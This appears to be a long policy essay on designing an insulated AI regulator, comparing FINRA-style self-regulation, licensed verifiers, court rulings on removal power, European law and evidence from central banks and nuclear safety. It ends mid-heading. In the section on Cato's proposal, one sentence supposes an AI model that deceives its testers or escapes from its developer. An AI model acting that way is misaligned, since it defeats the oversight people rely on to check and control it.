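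Suppose tests find that a model can break into hospital networks, but the President wants it released anyway. If the Commerce Secretary runs the tests, the President may be able to get it released with a phone call. Under Thomas's design, he cannot dismiss the board or order its testers to change their finding. He would need the supervisor to reverse the decision on appeal, and a court could review the reasons. He may still get the model released, but he would leave a record that journalists and voters can use.

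The board gives less protection to a company the President dislikes. The supervisor could bring a case against that company without waiting for the private organisation. It would also approve the organisation's budget, veto board candidates and decide which rules take effect. A President could use these powers to weaken the organisation without dismissing anybody. A new self-regulator also would not stop the Commerce Department from sending another export letter like the one Anthropic received in June, unless Congress limited the use of the law behind such letters.

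A court might not accept that Thomas's board is private. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated members of the board that oversees company auditors as government officers, although Congress had set that board up as a private non-profit. The SEC appoints those members, whereas Thomas's board would choose its own, so his case is stronger but still uncertain.

### Licensed verifiers

A government can also license several private organisations to do the checking. In April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the objectives and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way of meeting them. For example, officials might set the highest acceptable chance that a model will help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and private regulators would work out how to measure and reduce that chance. *Regulatory Markets*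 argues, much as Dahl does, that the objectives should stay in public hands because many choices about AI are choices of values.

Public officials would still need information of their own. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) recommends a national register of frontier models. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training data, test results and known dangers. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so officials could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration. This would let the government act even if a private regulator had missed a problem.

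The July text of the FRONTIER Act adopts part of this idea. Licensed auditors, called independent verification organisations, would examine the largest developers every six months and send their findings to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. Each developer would write its own safety framework, and the auditors would judge whether the framework and the company's practices were adequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, points out that a company counts as one of the largest developers only if it passes both a revenue and a spending threshold. A research venture that spent far more than $10 billion but had nothing to sell would escape the strictest checks.

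Developers would choose their verifiers. King expects this to reward good work, because developers won't want to hire slow or incompetent verifiers. But they may also prefer lenient ones. Suppose a verifier has five clients that each pay it $10 million a year. If reporting a harsh finding gives it a 50% chance of losing the client, doing so costs it $5 million a year on average. If the Commerce Department revokes its licence for a false pass, it loses $50 million a year. The verifier therefore gains financially from honesty only if the chance of being caught is above 10%, so the department would have to repeat some of the tests itself.

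Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A developer that accepts oversight from a government-authorised private body and meets its standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Several bodies would compete, and they would oversee whole companies instead of single models because models change too often to make a stable legal target.

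Under SB 813, a 2025 California bill, the state's Attorney General would have licensed private regulators, and developers that met their standards would have received a shield against claims for harm, according to The Dispatch. That protection is least attractive to a company with little money, which could never pay the damages anyway but might still build a dangerous model. There is also political resistance. Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies, as Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*.

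### Standard-setters cut off from their funders

Gadinis thinks outside checks on AI developers have already begun. In the spring of 2026 four developers gave METR, an independent testing organisation, a month's access to unreleased models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, found a general way around its safeguards and published the result. California registered inspectors in September. Gadinis thinks inspectors still lack a common written standard to inspect against, and he would create one the way accountants got theirs.

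In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards. Gadinis calls it a club, and the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board took over. Its members worked full time, gave up their positions in firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, has had a veto over who sits on the board but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions require the board's standards. The United States has a similar body of its own, the Financial Accounting Standards Board.

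Such protection has limits. The American board no longer had ties to companies, but they could still influence it through the Senate. In 1993 the board proposed that companies count the share options they gave executives as an expense. Companies objected, the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the plan in 1994, and the board backed down. It introduced the rule ten years later, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

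Accounting standards have force only because securities law requires listed companies to follow them. An AI standard would need a similar law, or customers and insurers who insisted on it.

| Model | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA's examiners | SEC, then the courts |
| Google's FARO | Each company at first, then the FARO | Audit firms | A federal department |
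| Hassabis's Standards Body | The body | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories | A federal overseer he does not name |
| Thomas's organisation | The organisation, or the supervisor if it fails to act | The organisation's staff | The supervisor, then the courts |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Each developer writes its framework; Commerce sets the terms for verifiers | A licensed verifier the developer chooses | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
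| Ball's private bodies | Competing private bodies | The same bodies | The government that authorises them |
| Accounting, in Gadinis's account | A board separated from its funders | Outside auditors | Public authorities can veto members but not standards |

### Whose worries the body would cover

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept that a body like FINRA could be reasonable but doubt that people would trust it. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, Tabassi advised the federal standards institute on AI, and Duffy is a digital policy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations. They expect the public to reject a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. A model might pass every test for hacking and biological weapons and then replace thousands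 of call-centre workers. To those workers, a government-backed pass would look like approval of an effect nobody had examined.

Google would deal with these matters through other laws. Its June paper discusses retraining, unemployment insurance and children's safety separately from the FARO. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is thereby helping to decide what counts as an AI problem. Thomas's organisation would also deal only with catastrophic risk. This limit has a good democratic justification, since nobody elected the organisation's governors to decide how many jobs a country should give up for cheaper services. But the narrow mandate is fair to the public only if elected officials take up the remaining issues, and Congress may feel that it has dealt with AI once it has created the body.

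Foreign governments present a similar problem. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan to resist treating an American body funded by American companies as the world's judge. Google hopes countries will agree to recognise one another's approvals. The accounting case suggests that such agreements might require the American body to change, because the SEC rejected a foreign industry club's rules until the club had changed.

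To answer the objection to industry funding, Nguyen and colleagues would separate writing safety standards from testing and pay for the standards entirely from sources outside the AI industry. Companies could pay for shared testing tools. Nguyen and colleagues compare company-funded evaluation with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. Thomas's levy is a weaker remedy, since it dilutes the industry's money but doesn't replace it. In *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, he responds to fears of capture by arguing that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that a self-regulator would make their role formal and public. This is true of their role in writing rules, but they could still lobby the supervisor and Congress in private.

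### What happened to self-regulation in finance

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress cannot simply copy FINRA, because FINRA did not stay as its designers intended. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Congress soon extended the approach to brokers outside the exchanges, which led to the creation of FINRA's predecessor. But self-regulators did not always do their job, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve, change and enforce their rules. Cato calls this the federalisation of self-regulation and concedes that some of it was justified.

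Court rulings also favor government supervision of private bodies that make or enforce rules. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set hours and wages for the rest. Four years later it upheld a law under which producers proposed prices and a public commission decided them. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the horse-racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules, and Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, an appeals court found in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through its fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case.

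Cato sees a dilemma in these limits. A loosely supervised private body exercises public power without answering to the public, while a tightly supervised one acquires the procedures and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Thomas avoids the clearest legal problems by having the supervisor approve every rule, hear appeals and impose the heaviest penalties. Each of these concessions moves a decision from a board the President cannot dismiss to an official he can. The private board would still draft rules, run tests and make the first ruling. These powers are worth protecting, because a supervisor who wants to overrule an unfavorable test result has to explain why, but they give the board much less independence than a commission used to have.

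Cato proposes several smaller bodies, each under an existing agency. One for hacking might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define which models count as frontier and set a minimum standard for all of them. Private bodies could write standards and run tests, but public officials would either make any decision to punish a company or block a model themselves or promptly review it before it took effect.

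Dividing the tests among existing departments would put each one under people who know the subject, but some dangers do not fit this division. No existing department covers a model that deceives its testers or escapes from its developer, and two would share responsibility for one that helps a criminal break into a virus laboratory. Developers might also seek out the most lenient body, a risk that Cato acknowledges. A single organisation could see all the results for a model, which is a reason to accept some of the concentration of power that worries Cato.

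*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) allows self-regulatory bodies a narrow role but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. Thomas would agree about oversight, since his design depends on a supervisor that can act when the private body does not. Some conservatives object to such bodies altogether. In 2025 the Washington Examiner published a case for abolishing them as an "administrative state inside the administrative state". But the Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued that one might still be the best choice for AI, because conventional federal rulemaking moves too slowly.

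Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give a public regulator every practical advantage he claims for a private one, including industry funding, faster procedures and higher pay. But he says Congress has never given a public regulator all of them together, and has repeatedly given them to self-regulators. The Federal Reserve and several other bank regulators come closer than he acknowledges, because they raise their own money and set their own pay scales. Their example weakens the claim that only a private body can move fast and hire well, so the case for a private body depends mostly on who can dismiss its board.

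## Whether an insulated agency is still legally possible

Congress could still pass a law creating an AI commission whose members the President could dismiss only for cause. But after the Supreme Court's two rulings of 29 June 2026, on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Reserve, courts would almost certainly refuse to enforce that limit.

### How the Court ended the old rule

In January 2025 the FTC, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, had three Democratic commissioners and two Republicans. President Trump named a new chair, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned, as departing chairs usually do. In March he dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the grounds for dismissal that the statute required, and told them that keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities.

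Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which followed a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In that case, Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, because he wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal. Humphrey died, and his executor sued for his back pay. A unanimous Court ruled the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that the FTC did no executive work, only "quasi-legislative" work such as filling in the details of statutes and "quasi-judicial" work such as deciding cases. Congress later created dozens of commissions on the same pattern.

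In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one President, who needs subordinates to carry out the laws and can answer for what they do only if he can dismiss them. The Court had applied this principle to a postmaster in 1926. Roberts also rejected the idea of "quasi" powers. In his view, an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law against private parties, as the FTC does when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them for penalties.

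An AI regulator that could refuse a licence or fine a developer would also be enforcing a law against private parties. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) concludes that the decision removes one of the most popular proposals for governing AI. The ruling covers only the FTC, and DLA Piper expects lower courts to work through the other agencies case by case (*Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026). The ruling doesn't change the FDA's position, because the President could already dismiss its commissioner at will (Tech Policy Press, *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter Is Misguided*). It therefore damages proposals for an AI regulator modelled on a central bank much more than proposals for one modelled on the FDA.

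Both sides of the Court appealed to democracy. Roberts argued that voters need to know whom to blame, and that an agency cut off from the President falls under the influence of Congress rather than escaping politics. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, replied that the voters' representatives had chosen independence for these agencies since 1887, and that more than a dozen Presidents had agreed. The Constitution does not mention dismissal, and she thought judges should leave such trade-offs to the elected branches. Supporters of presidential control over AI and those who trust legislatures more disagree in a similar way.

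Sotomayor also explained why the other safeguards of an agency's independence depend on protection from dismissal. Without it, a President can defeat a party-balance rule by dismissing everyone from the other party, cut fixed terms short, and reduce a board to its chair. When she wrote, the FTC had two commissioners left.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. Congress had given these agencies power to make rules and judge disputes as well as to enforce the law, perhaps because it thought the President would not control them. The President now controls them and could veto any bill to take those powers back. Gorsuch wants courts to limit how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over. The law firm Paul, Weiss thinks his opinion could encourage challenges to broad grants of rulemaking power. A statute that required an AI regulator to block any "unacceptable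 danger" would be easier to attack on this ground than one that listed the specific dangers.

### The FTC under a President who can dismiss its members

The FTC's investigation of AI companies shows how hard it is to judge an agency in this position from outside. On 30 September 2026, Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. On 14 October it sent each company a document demand of more than 50 pages. A source told Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the agency planned to compel top executives to testify.

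News of the investigation came one day after Trump signed his voluntary safety accord with the leaders of both companies. Public evidence doesn't show whether the commissioners acted on their own judgement or the White House wanted a threat to accompany the accord. The President could now order the commissioners to close the case against one company and press on with the other, and dismiss any who refused. Presidents have long influenced the FTC by choosing its chair and nominating its members, as Lawfare notes. But Slaughter and Bedoya could have published a dissent if they thought the commission was favouring one company.

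Roberts would say that voters at least know the investigation is Trump's responsibility. That clarity is useful, but only if voters learn enough to judge whether he is using the investigation well. The FTC also has no power to license new models, though it can punish a company for an unfair practice or a misleading safety claim.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

In August 2025 William Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance regulator, accused Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of claiming two homes at once as her main residence to get better mortgage terms. She denied the accusation, which concerned mortgages from 2021, before she joined the Fed. Within days Trump wrote to her that he was dismissing her for cause. No President had tried to remove a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history.

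In *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to let President Trump remove Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook while her lawsuit continued. The Court held that judges can review the President's reasons for removing a governor, and that he must tell her the evidence and give her a chance to reply. It also held that "cause" must mean a substantial failing, not a pretext for finding someone more agreeable. Trump can still try to remove Cook again if he follows the proper procedure.

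The government had not challenged the constitutionality of the Fed's protection, but Justice Clarence Thomas did in his dissent. Roberts responded that the Fed descended from the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in 1791 and 1816 and which influenced the money supply without being under the President's control. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* notes that the President could appoint only a fifth of those banks' directors, but predicts that historians will find Roberts's account superficial. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined Roberts in the FTC case, saw a serious tension between the two rulings.

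The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Fed the only exception so far, and infers that the Court might ask other agencies for a similar precedent from the founding era. An AI regulator has no obvious precedent from that time. Congress did not order safety inspections of steamboats until 1838, almost fifty years after it first met.

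Economists argue for insulating agencies because politicians sacrifice the future for short-term gains. This argument carries little legal weight here. It might apply to AI as well as to interest rates, but it would also apply to many other agencies. Sotomayor asked why the Court's principle should stop at monetary policy, and the majority answered by pointing to the Fed's historical lineage.

Congress could not easily avoid the problem by making the Fed the AI regulator. In a footnote, Roberts declined to say that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy. The Fed can probably go on setting rules for how banks use AI, because that is part of its existing supervision of banks, but judging whether a model could help someone make a virus is not. Legal protection also does not remove every kind of pressure. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook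 slaughter* argues that Trump has other ways to push the Fed towards lower interest rates.

### What Congress could use instead

The Congressional Research Service lists quorum requirements among the options for lawmakers who want to limit a President's influence over a commission. A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part before the agency can act, so the Senate can stop an agency by refusing to confirm new members. But a quorum gives no protection against a President who wants the agency to do nothing. After Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had two members, one short of its quorum, and could not decide cases for most of the year.

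An AI commission without a quorum would block every new model if the law required developers to get a licence first, but it could not stop any release if the law let developers go ahead unless the commission objected.

A supermajority rule could force the President's party to win over a member from the other side. Suppose a commission has five seats, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to approve a model. The President's three party members cannot approve it alone. If the President then dismisses the other two, a rule requiring four votes leaves the commission unable to approve any model, while a rule requiring four-fifths of the members in office lets the remaining three approve one. The four-vote rule protects against rushed approval, but the Congressional Research Service warns that supermajority rules can stop an agency from acting quickly or at all.

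Senate confirmation limits whom the President can appoint but not whom he can dismiss. It still discourages dismissal, because the Senate may reject his replacement and leave the seat empty. He can fill many vacancies with temporary appointees, but the law on temporary appointments excludes members of boards that run agencies outside the departments. Members of a separate AI commission would therefore be better protected from dismissal than an official inside the Commerce Department, particularly one whom the Secretary could appoint without Senate confirmation, as in the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

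Officials have procedural duties even when they are following the President's wishes. Congress can require an agency to publish a proposed rule, answer comments and give reasons that a court can review. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration because it had scrapped a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts without an adequate explanation. An AI law could require officials to publish their test results and reasons within a few days of blocking a model. Presidential control may improve some of the analysis that agencies publish. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) notes that independent agencies tended to produce weaker analysis while exempt from White House review.

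But procedural requirements do little to prevent inaction. Since a 1985 ruling, courts have usually declined to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, so a President who wanted to favour a developer could tell officials not to enforce the law against it. Congress also makes exceptions to these requirements. The 2018 export law that probably authorised the June letter to Anthropic exempts decisions under it from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review.

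Dedicated funding is still lawful. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve instead of annual requests to Congress. But such funding does not protect an agency whose own head turns it down. In February 2025 Russell Vought, Trump's acting director of the bureau, told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. The industry funding that Sunstein considers for his commission would have the same weakness if a President controlled the commission's members.

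The public promise that Sunstein suggests would gain some legal force if the President wrote it into a regulation. During the Watergate scandal the Attorney General issued a regulation protecting the special prosecutor's independence, and in 1974 the Supreme Court held that the executive had to obey it while it remained in force. A President who wanted to dismiss an AI commissioner would first have to withdraw the promise publicly, which would be embarrassing but not difficult. The Court also said in a 2010 case that a President may restrain himself but may not bind his successors.

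Protecting a private board, as Thomas proposes, avoids the dismissal problem for the people who run tests and draft standards. Wilf-Townsend sees this as a partial buffer, because the President cannot dismiss an auditor's leaders with a letter, and the government could award licences for long periods and end them only through a formal process. He does not think complete independence is possible or even desirable, because somebody has to answer to the public for the result. He also warns that a badly designed private system could be worse than a good public agency.

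Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, he proposes insulating the measurements of AI models instead of the political decisions about them. CAISI and competing private testers would establish what a model can do, and elected officials would decide what to do about it. A private tester that lost its independence would lose its accreditation.

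The weak point is that someone in government grants the accreditation. If the Commerce Secretary does it, a President can put pressure on testers through the Secretary. Independent findings are also not binding. In the June dispute over Anthropic's models, they would not have prevented the export letter, but they would have shown whether the danger was plausible.

### The parts of government the President cannot dismiss

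The FTC ruling leaves Congress free to create independent bodies that help it with its own work, as long as they do not enforce the law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, is an existing example. The President cannot dismiss its head, who serves for fifteen years. A similar AI testing office could examine frontier models and publish what it found, even if the White House disliked the results.

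Such an office could not block a model. It is also unclear whether it could force a developer to hand one over, because a court might see compulsory testing as carrying out a law against a private party. The office would also depend on Congress, which created an Office of Technology Assessment with its own expert staff in 1972. A new Republican majority closed that office in 1995 by cutting off its funding.

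Federal judges have the strongest protection from removal because they serve for life. Congress could require a judge's approval before the government blocked a model for more than a few days, just as a special court has approved foreign intelligence wiretaps since 1978. The judge would provide an independent check but could rule only on cases that officials brought. The Supreme Court also left open whether Congress may restrict the removal of members of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court. A similar tribunal could hear developers' appeals against an AI regulator, and its members might have a better claim to protection than the regulator's leaders.

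### Europe and Britain

In European Union law, how much discretion an agency's leaders have matters more than who can dismiss them. The leading case, from 1958, concerned the European Coal and Steel Community, the EU's forerunner. Its executive had left a scheme for subsidising scrap metal to two private bodies, and an Italian steel company called Meroni challenged its bill. The European Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks that judges can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because that would transfer responsibility for policy to a body the treaties did not mention.

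In 2014 the Court applied the doctrine less strictly. It let the EU's financial markets agency ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency, because the legislation set precise conditions for a ban. An EU agency for AI could probably test whether a model had crossed a threshold set in law, and perhaps suspend it, but the agency could not decide for itself how much risk Europeans should accept.

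The existing AI Office avoids this difficulty because it is not a separate agency. The Commission set it up in 2024 inside its digital policy department, and the EU's AI Act gives the powers over general-purpose models to the Commission itself. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So the Office's staff answer to an institution that also negotiates trade with the United States and promotes European industry.

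The AI Office is still further from electoral politics than the US Commerce Department. European Commissioners may not take instructions from national governments, and the European Parliament can remove them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally warn the Office about a dangerous model, although the Office does not have to act on the warning.

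EU countries could agree to insulate an AI regulator further. Their treaties forbid governments from instructing the European Central Bank and require independent supervision of data protection. In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled against Germany because the governments of its states had authority over the officials who supervised companies' use of personal data. Giving an EU-wide AI regulator both wide discretion and that degree of independence would probably require a new treaty provision, which every member state would have to ratify.

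In Britain the obstacle is political rather than constitutional. Ministers created the AI Security Institute in 2023 without an Act of Parliament. It has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, so it depends on developers' cooperation. Parliament could turn it into an independent regulator with an ordinary law. It did something similar in 1998, when it gave the Bank of England control of interest rates and let the Treasury override the Bank only in extreme economic circumstances. A later Parliament could repeal such a law by a simple majority, and ministers can influence a regulator without changing the law. In January 2025 the government, which wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, pushed out the chair of the competition authority and replaced him with a former head of Amazon's British business.

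### The American states

The ruling about the FTC interprets the President's powers under the federal Constitution, so it does not stop a state from protecting its own regulators from its governor. No state has yet done this for frontier AI. California's 2025 law, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, and state bodies check the disclosures. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Connecticut has a pilot programme for private verifiers, and Wilf-Townsend reports that in July Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers.

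California divides the work between two offices. Companies report serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which is part of the executive, and the Attorney General can sue companies that break the law. Californians elect the Attorney General separately, so the governor cannot dismiss him for bringing a case, though he still answers to voters. New York put its AI office inside its Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor appoints with the state Senate's consent.

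Either state could create a more insulated agency. California's constitution already gives its Public Utilities Commission five members with staggered six-year terms, and only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote in each house and for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. A California AI commission with the same protection would have several leading developers headquartered in its jurisdiction, but it would have less access than a federal agency to secret intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers. Congress could also take away its authority by overriding state rules on frontier models, and would not have to make the replacement regulator independent.

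## How insulated agencies have performed

The remaining legal ways to insulate an agency in the United States and Europe are worth pursuing only if insulation improves results. Economists have tested this most thoroughly for central banks, because almost every country has one and governments control them to different degrees. Studies of nuclear and drug regulators mostly measure the effect of requiring companies to get permission before they act, and a regulator that took orders from a minister would have much of the same effect.

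### Central banks and inflation

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared central bank independence with average inflation in sixteen rich countries from 1955 to 1988. It scored each bank on how freely it could set policy and use its tools. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks and inflation of about 3% a year. New Zealand and Spain, near the bottom of the scale, had about 8%. Growth and unemployment were much the same in both groups, so keeping inflation low did not seem to worsen either.

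The comparison cannot show that independence caused the low inflation. In the mid-1990s the economist Adam Posen argued that banks and investors dislike inflation and press governments to protect the central bank, so an independent bank is partly a sign that a country already wants stable prices. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* adds that the figures mix two currency systems. Until the early 1970s most of these countries tied their currencies to the dollar, which limited how far their inflation could differ from America's, regardless of how independent their central banks were by law.

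The pattern also did not hold in developing countries. *Central bank independence* (Nagel, 2026) describes a 1992 study by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti that found no link there between legal independence and inflation. When they instead measured independence by how often governments replaced the head of the central bank, they found that frequent replacement went with high inflation, though high inflation may also lead governments to replace the head.

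Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, later pooled 59 studies of how central bank independence affects inflation. They found strong publication bias, meaning that studies reporting an effect were more likely to be published, but still found a genuine effect after allowing for it. In separate work the same year, they let the effect vary by country and found it significant in only a minority of more than a hundred countries. *An Analysis of Monetary Policy Evidence and Theory through Meta-Analyses* (2025) describes a newer analysis that pooled 294 estimates. It found good evidence that independence lowers inflation in formerly communist economies, but could not rule out zero effect elsewhere.

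Combining weak studies does not make their results reliable, so the best recent work tracks each country as its laws change. In *Long run inflation*, Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) scored the legal independence of central banks in 155 countries from 1972 to 2023, during which 348 reforms increased independence and 95 reduced it. They estimate that moving from the least independent quarter of countries to the most independent quarter lowers long-run inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in a rich country and 10.3 in a developing one.

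The long-run figures are large because inflation carries over from year to year. Suppose a reform lowers inflation by one point in its first year, and 80% of any change persists into the next year. The long-run effect is then 1/(1 − 0.8), or five points. If 90% persists, it is ten points. A small error in measuring persistence therefore changes the estimate greatly.

Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, tried to isolate the effect of central bank reforms by using reforms in neighbouring countries, which may prompt a government to copy them but should not directly change inflation at home. That assumption is doubtful where neighbours were fighting inflation together, as many European countries were before they adopted the euro. In other tests they compared countries that made large reforms with similar ones that didn't. Reform reduced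 money supply growth in excess of economic growth by about 2–3%, and the full effect took around ten years. The benefits appeared in democracies but not in autocracies, and came mostly from reforms before 2001.

Nagel, who heads Germany's central bank and so has an interest in the answer, concludes that the effect of central bank independence on inflation often shrinks when economists allow for reverse causation but remains significant. That seems right for democracies that started with high inflation. There is much weaker evidence that a country with low inflation and a fairly independent central bank would gain from giving the bank more legal protection.

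### When politicians push anyway

Legal protection does not stop politicians from pressuring independent agencies. According to SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, about 10% of 118 central banks came under political pressure in an average year in the 2010s, including some with strong legal independence. The American example best known among economists is Richard Nixon's pressure on Fed chair Arthur Burns to cut interest rates before the 1972 election.

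In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) found more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials in presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016. Nixon accounted for 160 of them and Bill Clinton for six. Many of these contacts are not attempts at pressure, since a president may want advice in a recession, so Drechsel used a statistical model that treats the burst of contacts in late 1971 as mainly political. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7% over the next decade, with no gain in output or employment. The result holds when he adds Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s, but it still depends heavily on two presidents in an unusually inflationary period.

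The Fed had nearly all its present legal protections when Burns gave in to political pressure. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, find the same gap between law and practice elsewhere. They read news reports on 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024 and judged 38% of them politically motivated. The share was 13% in advanced economies and 48% in emerging ones. A country's score for legal independence barely predicted how often it changed governors for political reasons.

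After a political change of central bank governor, interest rates fell and inflation rose. Economic growth also rose for a while, an effect Drechsel did not find for the Fed. Forecasters also became quicker to expect lasting inflation. When inflation came in one point higher than they had predicted, they raised their forecast for the next year by 0.79 points under a political appointee, compared with 0.36 points under other governors.

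Most of the damage came under governors classed as unorthodox, such as those willing to help finance the government. Political appointees with conventional views did much less harm. But the classification was based on news from a governor's whole term, so a governor may have been classed as unorthodox partly for letting inflation rise.

The pressure on the Fed since 2025 has had different effects so far. Nagel reports work by two Bundesbank economists, Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, who measured market movements around President Trump's social media posts and press reports about the Fed. Interest rates on government debt fell, as they would if investors expected easier monetary policy. Share prices also fell, the dollar weakened and gold rose, but expected inflation did not rise. Frankovic and Karau think investors were worried about American institutions in general. Schnabel (2026), a member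 of the European Central Bank's executive board, warned in May that such pressure could do lasting damage by making people doubt that the Fed acts independently of politics.

### Nuclear safety after the 1974 split

A 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power in the United States. In 1965 scientists working for the commission estimated that a severe accident near a city could kill up to 45,000 people, and the commission kept their work from the public until 1973. Congress split the agency in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety in January 1975, and a separate body, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over research and promotion.

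Four years later, in March 1979, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes melted about half the fuel in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The two million people living nearby received an average dose of radiation smaller than that from a chest X-ray. The main official inquiry, ordered by President Jimmy Carter and led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found the NRC unable to do its job properly. It recommended making the agency less insulated by replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the President could dismiss at will. Carter kept the commission but gave its chair more power.

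No one has died from a radiation release at an American commercial power plant since then. The plants have also run at over 90% of their potential output since the early 2000s, up from less than 60% in 1980. The NRC deserves some of the credit, but so does the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body that the industry set up after Three Mile Island to inspect its own plants. Near misses still occurred. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the pressure.

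Even a good safety record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The NRC aims for no more than about one accident that damages the fuel per 10,000 years of reactor operation. American commercial reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years, with one core meltdown at a large plant. If the true risk were five times the target, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of seeing one meltdown or none. Seventy years of operation is therefore too short to show whether the NRC is meeting its goal or missing it badly, so nuclear regulators rely on engineering analysis and on counting smaller faults, such as pumps that fail a test.

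The safety record also doesn't isolate the effect of insulation. France built most of its reactors between the 1970s and the 1990s under inspectors who worked for ministers, and it did not create an independent nuclear safety authority until 2006. It has had no deaths from a radiation release at a power plant either. Separating the regulator from the promoter was still sensible, because an official whose job is to build reactors has a reason to hide an estimate that an accident could kill 45,000 people. But a government can separate the two roles without limiting its power to dismiss officials.

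### Why American reactors became expensive

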